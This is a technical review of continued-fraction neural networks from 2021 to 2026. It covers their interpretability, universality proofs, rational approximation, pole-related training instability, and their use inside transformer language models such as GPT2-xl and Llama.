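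Once the network has evaluated the terms, computing the continuants of one ladder takes about d steps, and computing the sum for each feature takes about d more. For L ladders and p features, the total is on the order of L·d·p steps. Evaluating the linear terms for a single prediction already takes that many, so computing the gradient adds little work. The same is true of an ordinary network, where backpropagation computes a gradient in a small multiple of the time a prediction takes. The formula is useful mainly because it breaks the slope down exactly by position in the ladder. In *CoFrGeNet*, Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues (2026) note that the 2021 work used continuants only to explain individual predictions. They also use continuants to speed up the evaluation of a ladder, which then needs one division instead of d.

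The result is a gradient, not a contribution. The formula assumes an exact reciprocal, but CoFrNets cap the reciprocal when its denominator is close to zero to avoid poles, so the formula does not apply where the cap is active.

### Reading interactions from a power series

To get attributions that describe the whole model and include interactions, Puri and colleagues expand the ladders into a power series around zero. The coefficient of x1 is then the global attribution of x1, and the coefficient of x1·x2 is the attribution of that interaction. For a sum of ladders, one adds up the coefficients of each monomial. The example ladder becomes

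0.667 + 1.111·x1 − 0.444·x2 − 0.037·x1² − 0.148·x1·x2 + 0.296·x2² + …

The negative coefficient of x1·x2 means that, near zero, raising x2 slightly weakens the effect of x1.

This method makes sense of the four fractions that approximate the product. Their sum expands into

x1·x2 + 0.02·x1³·x2 + 0.02·x1·x2³ + …

with no constant and no single-feature terms. The weights of 125 have cancelled, and the product stands alone with a coefficient of 1.

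But the series describes the ladder only near the point of expansion. At (0.1, 0.2) the terms above give 0.6974, and the true value is 0.6966. At (1, 2), where the true value is 1.3, adding more terms degree by degree does not help, and the running total ends up alternating between about 0.8 and 1.8. The cause is a pole at (−1, −2), where 1 + x2 + 1/(2 + x1) equals zero. This pole is exactly as far from the origin as (1, 2), in the opposite direction. A pole far from every data point can therefore spoil the explanation of ordinary inputs, just as the logarithm's behaviour at −1 spoiled its series at 3.

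Poles at imaginary inputs have the same effect. The ladder 1/(x + 1/x) simplifies to x/(1 + x²), which is smooth for every real x, but its series x − x³ + x⁵ − … diverges when x exceeds 1 because 1 + x² is zero at the square root of −1. Zero also has to be a sensible reference point. If the features are age and blood pressure in their usual units, the coefficients describe the function near an age and blood pressure of zero, which no living patient has. Centering the features on their averages avoids this, but patients far from the average may still fall outside the region of convergence.

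The number of coefficients also grows quickly. Puri and colleagues recommend Mathematica and give a command that expands each feature separately up to its d-th power, which produces up to (d + 1)^p coefficients for p features. At depth six, that means up to 49 coefficients for two features and 282 million for ten. Keeping only terms up to degree two is manageable, with 861 coefficients for 40 features, but it omits most of the series.

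Depth is also a poor guide to which interactions a ladder contains, because a single division produces interactions of every order. For example, the expansion of 1/(1 + x1 + x2 + x3), a ladder of depth one, includes 2·x1·x2 and −6·x1·x2·x3. Puri and colleagues describe the full ladders of CoFrNet-DL as capturing interactions up to an order that matches their depth, but a depth-two ladder can contain more than pairwise interactions.

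### Tests on functions with known formulas

Puri and colleagues first tested whether training produces ladders that can be read this way. For each of several standard test functions, they drew 300 points and fitted a single full ladder, with depth equal to the function's degree for polynomials and six otherwise. They reported the average error as a percentage of the range of the function's values.

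The error on the Matyas function, 0.26·(x1² + x2²) − 0.48·x1·x2, was 7.31%. The power series recovered the function's second-degree coefficients accurately, including that of x1·x2, and gave very small constant and linear coefficients, which are zero in the true function. The error on the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x1)² + 100·(x2 − x1²)², was 13.08%, and the series reproduced the function's general shape.

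Matyas is a favourable case. It can be rewritten as

0.25·(x1 − x2)² + 0.01·(x1 + x2)²,

and on any square centred at zero the second part never exceeds 4% of the function's maximum. The function is therefore almost entirely a square of one weighted sum, which a single division can approximate. A depth-two ladder cannot equal it exactly, because a0 + a2/(a1·a2 + 1) is never a polynomial of degree two when its terms are linear.

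The linear attributions from the power series also agreed with those from continuants. The two methods have to agree at the point of expansion, because the linear coefficients of a power series are by definition the gradient there. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that either is a good explanation.

The ladder had a lower error than a multilayer perceptron on nine of ten test functions. Puri and colleagues matched the two models in depth and approximately in number of parameters, which left the perceptrons with only one or two neurons per layer, according to their parameter formulas. With one neuron in the first layer, a perceptron can only compute a function of a single weighted sum of its inputs. The perceptron's error on Rosenbrock was 44.5%, whereas always predicting the middle value would give an error of 25% on a function whose values were spread evenly over their range. The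 ladders had errors from 7% to 36%, so they also fit some functions poorly, and in those cases the ladder's power series explains the model but not the function.

### Accuracy on real data

Puri and colleagues compared CoFrNet-DL and CoFrNet-D with other interpretable models, a multilayer perceptron and the best black-box results they knew of. The six tasks were classifying simulated waves (Waveform), telescope signals (Magic), credit-card defaults, small photographs (CIFAR10), film reviews (Sentiment) and insincere questions (Quora). Each score is the fraction of test cases classified correctly.

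| Method | Waveform | Magic | Credit card | CIFAR10 | Sentiment | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFrNet-DL | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CoFrNet-D | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Neural additive model | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| EBM | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Decision tree | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
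| Best black-box model | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

CoFrNet-DL scores far higher than the perceptron on the first four tasks, but the perceptron's scores there are not a credible baseline. Waveform has three classes of nearly equal size, with shares between 33.1% and 33.8% (Breiman, Friedman and colleagues, 2014, *waveform-5000*). The perceptron scored 0.34, the same as always guessing the largest class, so it had learned nothing. Carefully trained feed-forward networks do about as well as CoFrNet-DL on the same data. *Self-Normalizing Neural Networks* (2017) reports accuracies for seven types of these networks, ranging from 0.83 to 0.87 on Waveform and from 0.86 to 0.87 on Magic.

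Waveform cannot distinguish between the good models in any case. The notes in mldata's *datasets-UCI waveform-5000* give 86% as the best possible accuracy on a version of the data without the extra noise features, and adding pure noise cannot raise that limit. CoFrNet-DL's 0.87 and the neural additive model's 0.86 are both at the limit, within sampling error. Since the additive model reaches it, interactions between features hardly matter for this task. On all three tabular datasets, the best additive model comes within about one percentage point of CoFrNet-DL or beats it.

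The differences between the additive models' scores reflect training more than form. CoFrNet-D, the neural additive model and the EBM (which here apparently performs at the level of its additive part on most tasks) have similar restrictions, yet their scores differ widely. CoFrNet-D scores 17 points below the neural additive model on Waveform but 30 points above it on film reviews, where the neural additive model is at chance level. Because CoFrNet-D is additive and scores 0.80 on those reviews, additivity does not explain the other models' failure there.

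Full ladders made the most difference on photographs. Adding them to the single-feature ladders raised the accuracy on CIFAR10 from 0.38 to 0.87. Puri and colleagues also trained CoFrNet-DL on ImageNet, 14 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and report an accuracy of 0.69, comparable to that of ResNet-18, a standard image network of modest size. Both results are surprisingly high for a model that treats an image as a list of numbers. Successful image networks usually rely on convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image, but Puri and colleagues mention it only as a possible extension. The ImageNet result is hard to assess because they don't give the model's depth, its number of ladders or any example explanations.

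### How readable the accurate model is

CoFrNet-D is easy to read but performed much worse than CoFrNet-DL on most tasks, so the case for the design depends on whether people can read CoFrNet-DL. In the experiments, CoFrNet-DL had one ladder per feature and up to 50 full ladders, with depths of up to 50. Depths of 12 or less usually worked best. Even eleven full ladders with depths from 2 to 12 contain 88 linear terms. For the 40 features of Waveform, those terms have 3,608 numbers, all of which can influence the effect of any feature. Nobody can understand that many numbers by inspection, and a power series in 40 features is not much easier to understand.

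For the three tabular datasets, Puri and colleagues instead plot the curves of the most important single-feature ladders. These curves describe the additive part of the model exactly, but they may not show a feature's effect on the prediction, because the full ladders also contain single-feature effects. For example, if the ladder for x1 computes 3·x1 and a full ladder has −3·x1 in its top term, the two cancel. The plot then shows a steep rising line for x1 even though x1 has no effect on the prediction. A GA2M reduces this problem by fitting its single-feature curves first. Puri and colleagues mention the option of training new ladders on the remaining errors, but call joint training of all ladders the most natural choice.

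Waveform is a rare dataset on which the feature ranking can be checked against known facts. The three most important features in the CoFrNet-DL model were X7, X11 and X33. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Waveform Database Generator (Version 2)* (1988), the last 19 of the 40 features, including X33, are pure noise. Either the model relied on noise to some extent, or the ranking of its single-feature ladders does not reflect what the whole model uses. Puri and colleagues write that the important features seem to make sense for each task. They do for credit cards, where the top features include the repayment status and the bill amount, but plausible explanations are easy to find when features have familiar names. Waveform's features are only numbered, which rules out such explanations.

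The explanations for images cover the whole model, including its full ladders. Each explanation uses the continuant formula to compute a gradient for every pixel of a particular photograph. Puri and colleagues observe that these gradients often highlight an aeroplane's wings or an animal's face. People read them as they would any other network's gradient map, so for images the model's readable form adds little beyond a closed formula for the gradients.

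For text, each feature is one coordinate of a word's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. A review of up to 250 words with 50 numbers each has 12,500 features. A reader can't interpret a curve for one coordinate at one position, so Puri and colleagues instead list the most important words, such as "good" and "bad" for film reviews and "some" and "people" for insincere questions. These lists don't show how a word changes the prediction or what it interacts with.

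The released software has the same gap. The version notes (*Releases*) for AIX360, an explanation toolkit founded at IBM, describe CoFrNets as directly interpretable and particularly suitable for tabular and text data. The explainer documented in AIX360's *Directly Interpretable Unsupervised Explainers* can either return feature importances or print the ladder for one chosen feature. Neither mode displays interactions, although they are the reason to prefer CoFrNet-DL to an additive model.

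## 2021: The proof that continued-fraction networks are universal

Puri and colleagues introduced CoFrNets and proved in the same paper that sums of ladders can approximate any continuous function. They first show that polynomials are dense, then that a sum of ladders can equal any polynomial exactly.

The first part of the proof concerns sums of terms such as c·(u1·x)·(u2·x), where each u·x is a weighted sum of the features. These sums multiply out to ordinary polynomials, which are dense by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, so this part restates a known fact. The second part, which produces products from fractions, is new.

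### Euler's formula

Puri and colleagues use an identity of Leonhard Euler:

a0/(1 − a1/(1 + a1 − a2/(1 + a2 − … − a_d/(1 + a_d)))) = a0 + a0·a1 + a0·a1·a2 + … + a0·a1·…·a_d.

To see why it holds, write T_k for 1 + a_k + a_k·a_(k+1) + … + a_k·…·a_d. Then T_k = 1 + a_k·T_(k+1), and rearranging gives

1/T_k = 1 − a_k/(a_k + 1/T_(k+1)).

The right-hand side of Euler's formula is a0·T_1, which equals a0 divided by 1/T_1. Substituting the expression above for 1/T_1, then for 1/T_2, and so on down to T_d = 1 + a_d, builds the continued fraction one level at a time.

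A ladder that stops one level earlier gives the same sum without its last product. Subtracting the shorter ladder from the longer one therefore leaves only a0·a1·…·a_d. For x1·x2, take a0 = 1, a1 = x1 and a2 = x2:

1/(1 − x1/(1 + x1 − x2/(1 + x2))) = 1 + x1 + x1·x2,

1/(1 − x1/(1 + x1)) = 1 + x1.

At (0.9, 0.1), the bottom fraction of the longer ladder is 0.1/1.1 = 0.0909. The next level gives 0.9/(1.9 − 0.0909) = 0.4975, and the top gives 1/(1 − 0.4975) = 1.99. The shorter ladder gives 1/(1 − 0.9/1.9) = 1.9. The difference is 0.09, which is the product of 0.9 and 0.1.

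Other monomials work the same way. For 3·x1²·x2, set a0 = 3, a1 = a2 = x1 and a3 = x2. Every polynomial is a sum of monomials, so sums of ladders include all polynomials and are dense.

The fractions can have poles. At x1 = −1 the shorter ladder divides by zero, although 1 + x1 is defined there. Puri and colleagues assume that all features lie between 0 and 1, so every denominator is positive if each a_k after a0 is a single feature. But for a monomial of degree d, the top denominator falls to 1/(d + 1) when all the features equal 1, and CoFrNets cap the reciprocal of small denominators. Replacing each feature x with x/2 in the ladder and multiplying the result by 2^d keeps every denominator at 1/2 or above.

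### The trained ladders have different numerators

The ladders in the proof have numerators such as −x1 and −x2, while the numerators in a trained CoFrNet are all 1. Puri and colleagues note that continued fractions can be rewritten from one form to the other, and use the forms interchangeably. Rewriting is harmless when the terms are numbers, but here it makes some linear terms nonlinear. With numerators of 1, the longer ladder above has the terms 1, −(1 + x1)/x1 and x1·(1 + x2)/x2, and the last two are undefined where x1 and x2, respectively, are zero.

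No other choice of weights can close this gap, because a finite sum of ladders with linear terms and numerators of 1 never equals x1·x2. Far out along a straight line such as (t, t), any term that is not constant becomes large, so its reciprocal approaches zero and the ladder approaches its top term, which grows at most in proportion to t. Constant terms complicate the argument but do not change the conclusion. For example, 1/(0 + 1/a2) equals a2, which is still linear. A sum of ladders therefore grows at most in proportion to t along almost every line, while the product grows as t².

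The exact-representation part of the theorem is therefore false for the networks people train. But universality requires only approximation, which an older argument proves.

### Why the trained kind is universal anyway

Let t be any weighted sum of the features, and let h be small enough that h·t stays between −1 and 1 on the whole region. Then

[1/(1 − h·t) + 1/(1 + h·t) − 2]/(2·h²) = t²/(1 − h²·t²),

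which approaches t² as h shrinks. The left-hand side consists of two ladders with one division each and a constant. Using it for t = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2, and taking a quarter of the difference, gives the four-fraction approximation of x1·x2 with c = 1/h.

The k-th derivative of 1/(1 − s·t) with respect to s is k!·t^k at s = 0, so the derivative argument that Leshno and colleagues used in 1993 gives the higher powers. Linear combinations of such powers include every polynomial, so even ladders with a single division are universal if the network can use any number of them.

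Their 1993 theorem requires an activation that is bounded on every bounded interval, so it does not apply to 1/z. It does apply to the capped reciprocal that CoFrNets use in practice, which is bounded, jumps only at zero and is not a polynomial. The universality of the trained networks is therefore an inference from this theorem and does not follow from the Euler-formula proof.

The result also holds for deeper ladders, since setting the lower terms of a ladder to constants only shifts the constant in the term above them. CoFrNet-F and CoFrNet-DL are universal if they can have any number of full ladders. CoFrNet-D is universal only among additive functions, by the same argument applied to one feature at a time.

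*CoFrGeNet*, by Dhurandhar and colleagues, writes ladders with numerators of 1 and cites the 2021 paper for their universality. These ladders are universal, but the 2021 proof is the wrong one to cite for them. *Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models*, by Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues (2026), does the same.

The two proofs also lead to very different networks. Euler's ladders represent the product exactly with weights of 1 and −1. The four fractions need larger output weights as the tolerance shrinks, reaching 125,000 for an error of 0.0004, and their contributions almost cancel. A pair of Euler ladders is also easier to read because the factors of the monomial appear one by one in the numerators, but training cannot produce that pattern when every numerator is fixed at 1.

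### Does the proof avoid infinite width?

Puri and colleagues contrast their strategy with the typical one for neural networks, which they say relies on infinite width or depth. Each approximation in their proof uses finitely many ladders of finite depth, but Cybenko's theorem and every other universality theorem in this history also use a finite network for each approximation. As the tolerance shrinks, the polynomials in Puri and colleagues' proof need more monomials of higher degree, which require more and deeper ladders.

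Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Along a straight line, a sum of L trained ladders with d divisions each is a ratio of polynomials whose numerator has degree at most L·d + 1, so the sum can cross zero at most L·d + 1 times. If the target is a wave that swings between −1 and 1 more often than that, the error is at least 1 somewhere. L·d therefore can't be bounded, though L or d alone might be.

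With one feature, Euler's formula can replace width with depth. Any polynomial whose coefficients are all positive needs only one ladder. For example, 2 + 3x + 6x² takes a ladder with a0 = 2, a1 = 1.5x and a2 = 2x. Any polynomial in x is the difference of two such polynomials, so two ladders of unlimited depth are enough to approximate every continuous function of one feature. With several features, the published proof needs more and more ladders. In ordinary networks, depth can similarly replace width for any number of features. Mukherjee and Talukdar cite a 2017 result by Hanin and Sellke that ReLU networks with n features need only n + 1 neurons per layer if their depth is unlimited.

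The typical strategy is also hard to identify. Pinkus lists four papers from 1989 alone that proved density in four different ways, using a discretised inverse Radon transform, the Hahn–Banach theorem, an integral representation, and Stone–Weierstrass. Puri and colleagues also use Stone–Weierstrass, and their new contribution is to obtain the products with Euler's formula.

The paper explains that the Hahn–Banach argument does not apply directly because some ladders have poles and are not continuous. Leaving out those ladders allows the argument to start as usual, since sums of the remaining ladders are continuous.

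### Sparse polynomials

The Euler construction represents a polynomial with |S| non-constant monomials using at most 2|S| + 1 ladders: two for each monomial and one for the constant. Puri and colleagues compare this with the Lasso, a form of linear regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to zero. To find a few important monomials, the Lasso must start with a coefficient for every candidate monomial, which they estimate takes about p^d coefficients for p features and degree d.

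For a target with five monomials of degree 6 in 40 features, eleven ladders are enough. They contain about 5,300 adjustable weights if every numerator and denominator has its own. The estimate p^d gives 4.1 billion coefficients for the Lasso, but it counts x1·x2 and x2·x1 separately. Counting each monomial once gives 9.4 million coefficients, which is still far more than the number of weights in the ladders.

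This compactness comes from writing each monomial as a product of weighted sums, not from the fractions. With units that directly multiply six weighted sums, five units and a constant would be enough, with no division and no poles. The older argument also does not give the same count for the trained ladders, because it writes a product of k different features as a combination of k-th powers, which takes 2^(k−1) weighted sums with the standard identity, or 512 for ten features. Deeper ladders with numerators of 1 may do better, but Euler's formula does not prove this.

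A small representation is useful only if training can find it. The Lasso has many coefficients, but its training problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. Puri and colleagues write that the number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in d·log p. Fitting the ladders is not a convex problem, and no theorem guarantees that gradient descent will find the five monomials. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that a model that can represent a rich class of functions can't necessarily learn it, and they leave efficient learning of sparse polynomials to future work.

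### Why fractions can need fewer parts than polynomials

The Euler proof turns fractions into polynomials, so it cannot show any advantage of fractions over polynomials. The best-known evidence for such an advantage concerns the function |x| between −1 and 1. *The surprising power of rational functions* (2009) explains that polynomials of low degree have difficulty fitting this function because it has a sharp corner at zero. The error of the best polynomial of degree n is about 0.28/n, so an error of 0.001 requires a degree of about 280.

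In 1964 Donald Newman published a proof that ratios of polynomials do far better. His construction uses

p(x) = (x + 1)·(x + r)·(x + r²)·…·(x + r^(n−1)), with r = e^(−1/√n),

and approximates |x| by

x·(p(x) − p(−x))/(p(x) + p(−x)).

For positive x, each factor of p(−x) is smaller in size than the matching factor of p(x), so p(−x) is tiny compared with p(x) unless x is very close to zero, and the expression is close to x. For negative x the sizes are reversed, and the expression is close to −x. The numbers 1, r, r², … cluster near zero, which concentrates the accuracy around the corner. With n = 4, the largest error is about 0.028, compared with about 0.07 for the best polynomial of degree 4.

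Stahl (1993), in *Best Uniform Rational Approximation of x^α on [0, 1]*, reports Newman's result that the error of the best ratio of polynomials of degree at most n lies between ½·e^(−9√n) and 3·e^(−√n). Stahl also gives the exact limiting rate, 8·e^(−π√n). At n = 100 this is about 2·10^(−13), while the best polynomial of degree 100 has an error of 0.0028. A ratio of degree less than 10 is enough for an error of 0.001. Stahl adds that Newman's surprising result follows almost immediately from work by Zolotarev in 1877.

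The result applies to trained ladders with one feature. Repeated division with remainder, as in Euclid's algorithm, turns almost every ratio of two polynomials of equal degree into a ladder with linear terms and numerators of 1. A single ladder with about ten divisions can therefore fit |x| to within 0.001.

But this is an advantage over polynomials, not over neural networks in general. A ReLU network represents |x| exactly with two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Newman's result is also no reason to prefer fractions for a smooth function such as x1·x2, which has no corner and is itself a polynomial.

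### The 2026 error bound for CFNN

A newer design has learned numerators. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CFNN*, use fractions of the form

a0 + b0/(a1 + b1/(a2 + …)),

where each a_i and b_i is a polynomial of degree p in its own weighted sum of the features. Even with p = 1, this form includes Euler's ladders. One such fraction can equal the product exactly:

−(1 + x1) + 1/(1 − x1/(1 + x1 − x2/(1 + x2))) = x1·x2.

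The approximation theorem covers far fewer functions than the model can represent. It bounds the largest error by a constant times e^(−c√(L·p)), where L is the number of levels and c depends on the target. The bound applies to a single projected variable z = w·x + b, so the target must be a function of one weighted sum, which the product x1·x2 is not. Along the line x1 + x2 = 1, the product rises from 0 to 1/4 and falls back to 0, so every function of x1 + x2 has an error of at least 1/8 somewhere on that line. No other weighted sum gives a smaller worst-case error. The claim that the rate can be independent of the number of features also requires a target that varies in very few directions.

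Wang and colleagues describe the error as decaying exponentially in L·p, but the exponent contains the square root of L·p, so doubling the number of correct digits requires making L·p about four times as large. They state the theorem without a proof. The rate is plausible for continuous functions with a few corners, because a fraction with L levels of degree p is a ratio of polynomials of degree about L·p, and Newman's rate for degree n is also exponential in √n. They state it for every piecewise analytic function, but it cannot hold for those with jumps. A fraction without poles is continuous, so its error near a jump of height 1 is at least 1/2, however large L and p are.

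The bound also gives no reason to make the fraction deep, because it is the same for ten levels of degree 10 as for one level of degree 100, and the single level needs far fewer projection weights. Wang and colleagues say that ReLU networks typically achieve slower, polynomial rates than theirs on non-smooth functions, but two ReLU neurons represent the non-smooth function |x| exactly.

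## 2021–2026: Training continued fractions, from small tables to language models

A continued-fraction network divides by quantities that change during training and can pass through zero. For example, a single unit might compute 1/z, where z = w·x + b. If z is 0.01 for a training example whose correct output is 1, the unit outputs 100. The slope of 1/z is −1/z², here −10,000, so the slope of the squared error with respect to b is about −2 million. At a learning rate of 0.001, one step of gradient descent raises b by about 1,980. The unit's output is then about 0.0005 and its slope is less than a millionth in magnitude, so it has almost stopped learning.

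Nesting makes this worse, because a change in a lower term passes through several reciprocals. Two denominators of 0.1 multiply its effect by 10,000. Near-zero denominators are also common. If z is negative for one example and positive for another, 1/z has a pole on the line between them.

### The 2021 cap

Puri and colleagues replaced 1/z with sgn(z)/max(|z|, ε) and set ε to 0.1. This keeps the unit's output between −10 and 10 and its slope no steeper than 100. But when z is between −0.1 and 0.1, the output is constant except for a jump from −10 to 10 at zero. The gradient in this range is zero, so an example that falls there does not help train the unit or any term below it in the ladder.

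No value of ε avoids both problems. Reducing it to 0.01 narrows the band but makes the jump ten times larger and the steepest slope a hundred times greater. Increasing it flattens more of the function. Puri and colleagues acknowledged that the cap may limit what the network can express. They considered forcing every denominator to be positive but thought this could be too restrictive and hard to compute. They also suggested training a ladder one level at a time. Designs from 2026 use both ideas.

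### CFNN: shallow fractions, experts and squared denominators

The basic form of CFNN, the March 2026 design with learned numerators, is very unstable. In one run, the training error rose to the order of 10 million before partly falling back. Wang and colleagues also fitted e^(x1 + x2 + x3) at depths from 2 to 15. The basic form did best near depth 4, became much worse at depth 6 and only partly recovered at greater depths. A deeper fraction can represent everything a shallower one can, since setting a numerator to zero removes the levels below it. The decline is therefore a failure of training, and it occurs even though the target depends on a single weighted sum of the features.

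Wang and colleagues propose three variants:

- CFNN-Boost combines shallow fractions by boosting, as an EBM combines trees.
- CFNN-MoE is a mixture of experts. Several small fractions each handle a region of the input space, and a gating function decides how much weight each gets for a given input.
- CFNN-Hybrid adds a linear function to a sum of separate units P/(Q² + γ), where P and Q are polynomials and γ is 1. The denominator is at least 1 everywhere, so there are no poles.

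To compare stability, they measured how much the gradient fluctuated while the networks learned two rapidly oscillating functions. The standard deviation was 9.69 for the basic form, 0.68 for Hybrid, 0.33 for MoE and 0.01 for Boost. In the depth test, Hybrid reached the lowest error, while MoE and Boost levelled off at higher errors despite their steadier gradients.

Only Hybrid rules out poles completely. An MoE expert keeps its lowest denominator at 1 or above, but with three or more levels, a denominator higher up can still reach zero. Any bound on the slope of a Hybrid unit must depend on the polynomials' coefficients, although Wang and colleagues state one that depends only on γ and the polynomials' degree. The unit 1/((1000t)² + 1), for example, has a slope that reaches about 650 near t = 0.

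Hybrid gains stability by dropping the nesting, so it is no longer a continued fraction. It is still universal if P and Q are polynomials in a weighted sum t, as in the basic form. Choosing P = 1 and Q = t gives the activation 1/(t² + 1), which is bounded and not a polynomial, so the 1993 theorem of Leshno and colleagues applies. Hybrid can also represent x1·x2 exactly, using the formula with two squares and setting Q = 0 in both units, but then both denominators equal 1 and the division has no effect.

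With about 200 parameters per model, all three variants were more accurate than an ordinary network on four synthetic functions, but less accurate than a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. Hybrid scored higher than CoFrNet-DL on two datasets from the 2021 experiments, by four percentage points on film reviews and six on insincere questions. Wang and colleagues say that all models received the same input, the average of a text's word embeddings, but they took the CoFrNet scores from the 2021 paper, where the input was a list of up to 250 separate embeddings. The gain may therefore come partly from the difference in input.

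### CoFrGeNet: ladders inside a language model

CoFrGeNet, presented at the ICML conference in July 2026, puts ladders inside a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, a small multilayer perceptron that processes each token separately. In GPT2-xl, each list has 1,600 numbers. The feedforward part expands it to 6,400 numbers and shrinks it back, using about 20 million weights per block, twice as many as attention.

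Dhurandhar and colleagues replace the feedforward part, the attention part or both. Their replacement for the feedforward part computes

y = U·x + V·z,

where x is the part's input, U is an ordinary matrix and z contains the fractional parts of a few ladders. The top terms of the ladders are linear, so U absorbs them. To replace attention, ladders compute a score for each position in the text, and the model averages the earlier tokens with weights based on these scores.

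A ladder that reads several tokens at once can give a model access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. *CoFrGeNets*, the slides for the ICML talk by Dhurandhar, Vijil and colleagues, lists a small Shakespeare model whose validation loss fell to 0.009, compared with 1.46 for the original. The small model's full ladders almost certainly gave each token access to later ones. The final designs prevent this.

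With both parts of GPT2-xl replaced, the model took 629 microseconds to process a sample using the continuant form, which divides once per ladder, and 5,899 when dividing at every level. The continuant form also applies the cap only once, which distorts the function less. For example, 1/(a1 + 1/a2) is 0.048 when a1 = 1 and a2 = 0.05, but capping every reciprocal at 10 gives 1/11, or 0.091. The continuant form, a2/(a1·a2 + 1) = 0.05/1.05, gives the correct value because its denominator needs no cap.

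One division can still fail, so CoFrGeNet trains the deeper terms later. It trains only the linear part at first, then starts training the terms at depth 1 halfway through the run, those at depth 2 after three quarters of it, and each deeper level halfway through the steps that remain. In a run of 600,000 steps, it trains the terms at depth 5 only during the last 18,750.

The next table shows results for GPT2-xl trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 18 corresponds to choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

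| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on Wikitext2 | Without late training of deeper terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT2-xl | 1.5 billion | 18.30 | – |
| Ladders for feedforward | 985 million | 17.12 | 26.71 |
| Ladders for attention | 1.21 billion | 18.22 | 21.82 |
| Ladders for both | 798 million | 17.96 | 23.87 |

Dhurandhar and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters on two trillion tokens. It averaged 64.8% on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. A version with ladders in place of the feedforward part had 2.1 billion parameters and averaged 64.6%, and it trained in 6.6 days instead of 8.5. Replacing both the attention and feedforward parts reduced the size to 1.8 billion parameters and the average to 62.5%.

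### Gates and logarithms

In a November 2026 paper on gated feedforward layers, Dhurandhar and colleagues try to make late training unnecessary and describe a gate in front of the ladders. The layer computes two linear projections of its input, applies the activation swish(t) = t/(1 + e^(−t)) to one of them and multiplies the two results element by element. Most of the savings come from skipping the input expansion that an ordinary feedforward layer performs first.

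The gate can already compute the product x1·x2 without any fraction. Since swish(t) − swish(−t) = t,

x1·swish(x2) − x1·swish(−x2) = x1·x2.

Two gated numbers are enough, so in this design the ladders are no longer needed to produce interactions.

To stabilise training, Dhurandhar and colleagues compute the size of the capped ratio A/B as exp(log|A| − log|B|) and restore the sign separately. With this change and no late training, perplexity on Wikitext2 was 17.14, compared with 26.71 for ordinary division. They attribute the improvement to logarithms compressing the range of values, which they say makes the gradients smoother. But the two expressions and their gradients are mathematically equal wherever A is not zero, so the improvement must come from rounding or from how the software computes gradients. One candidate is CoFrGeNet's own gradient routine, which uses the formula for an uncapped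 fraction even where the cap is active.

### Spec-CoFrGeNet: a rule that excludes poles

*Spec-CoFrGeNet* (Pal, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2026), also from November, removes the cap. They found that a Llama model with ladders trained more slowly and less stably with ε = 0.01 than with larger values, and that an image model became unstable even at 0.1 and 0.2. They therefore restrict the ladder's terms so that no pole can occur.

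They write the fractional part of a ladder with minus signs:

f = 1/(a1 − 1/(a2 − … − 1/a_d)).

If the terms can take any sign, this is equivalent to the earlier form, because flipping the sign of every second term turns the minus signs into plus signs. Now place the terms on the diagonal of a matrix T, with ones directly above and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a matrix is called tridiagonal. For d = 3, its rows are (a1, 1, 0), (1, a2, 1) and (0, 1, a3). Expanding the determinant along the first row gives

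det T(a1, …, a_d) = a1·det T(a2, …, a_d) − det T(a3, …, a_d).

This is the continuant recursion with a minus sign, so

f = det T(a2, …, a_d) / det T(a1, …, a_d).

The numerator and denominator cannot both be zero, because the recursion would then make every shorter determinant zero, including the empty one, which is always 1. The ladder therefore has a pole exactly where T is singular, meaning that one of its eigenvalues is zero.

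Gershgorin's theorem gives a simple way to prevent this. Let λ be an eigenvalue of T with eigenvector v, and let v_i be the largest entry of v in absolute value. Row i of T·v = λ·v implies that (λ − a_i)·v_i equals the sum of the neighbouring entries of v. No neighbour is larger than v_i in absolute value, so λ is within 1 of a_i if v_i has one neighbour, and within 2 if it has two. Zero is therefore not an eigenvalue if the first and last terms are greater than 1 in absolute value and all the others are greater than 2.

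To satisfy this rule, Pal and colleagues define each term as

a_i = ρ_i + log(1 + e^(w_i·x)) + δ,

where ρ_i is 1 for the first and last terms and 2 for the others, and δ is 0.001. The logarithm is the softplus function, a smooth curve that is always positive. This is close to the idea that Puri and colleagues had set aside in 2021.

At depth 2 the ladder is

f = 1/(a1 − 1/a2) = a2/(a1·a2 − 1),

with poles along the curve a1·a2 = 1. If both terms exceed 1, so does their product, and there is no pole. The rule is sufficient but not necessary. It also excludes a1 = a2 = 0.5, where f is a harmless −0.67.

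Outputs can still be large. At a1 = a2 = 1.001, f is about 500. At any depth, all eigenvalues are greater than δ, so f is below 1/δ, here 1,000. δ therefore limits the output in much the same way as ε, although Pal and colleagues contrast the two, saying that ε directly sets the scale of the output. The advantage of the new form is that it is smooth, with no jump or flat band, and the softplus curve levels off as a term approaches its limit. At depth 2, the slope with respect to w1·x is never steeper than about 125.

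When Pal and colleagues used softplus terms without the margin ρ_i, the denominators became tiny for some inputs and training broke down.

Sums of these ladders are still universal approximators by the 1993 theorem, because a ladder with its lower terms held constant is a smooth, bounded, non-polynomial activation.

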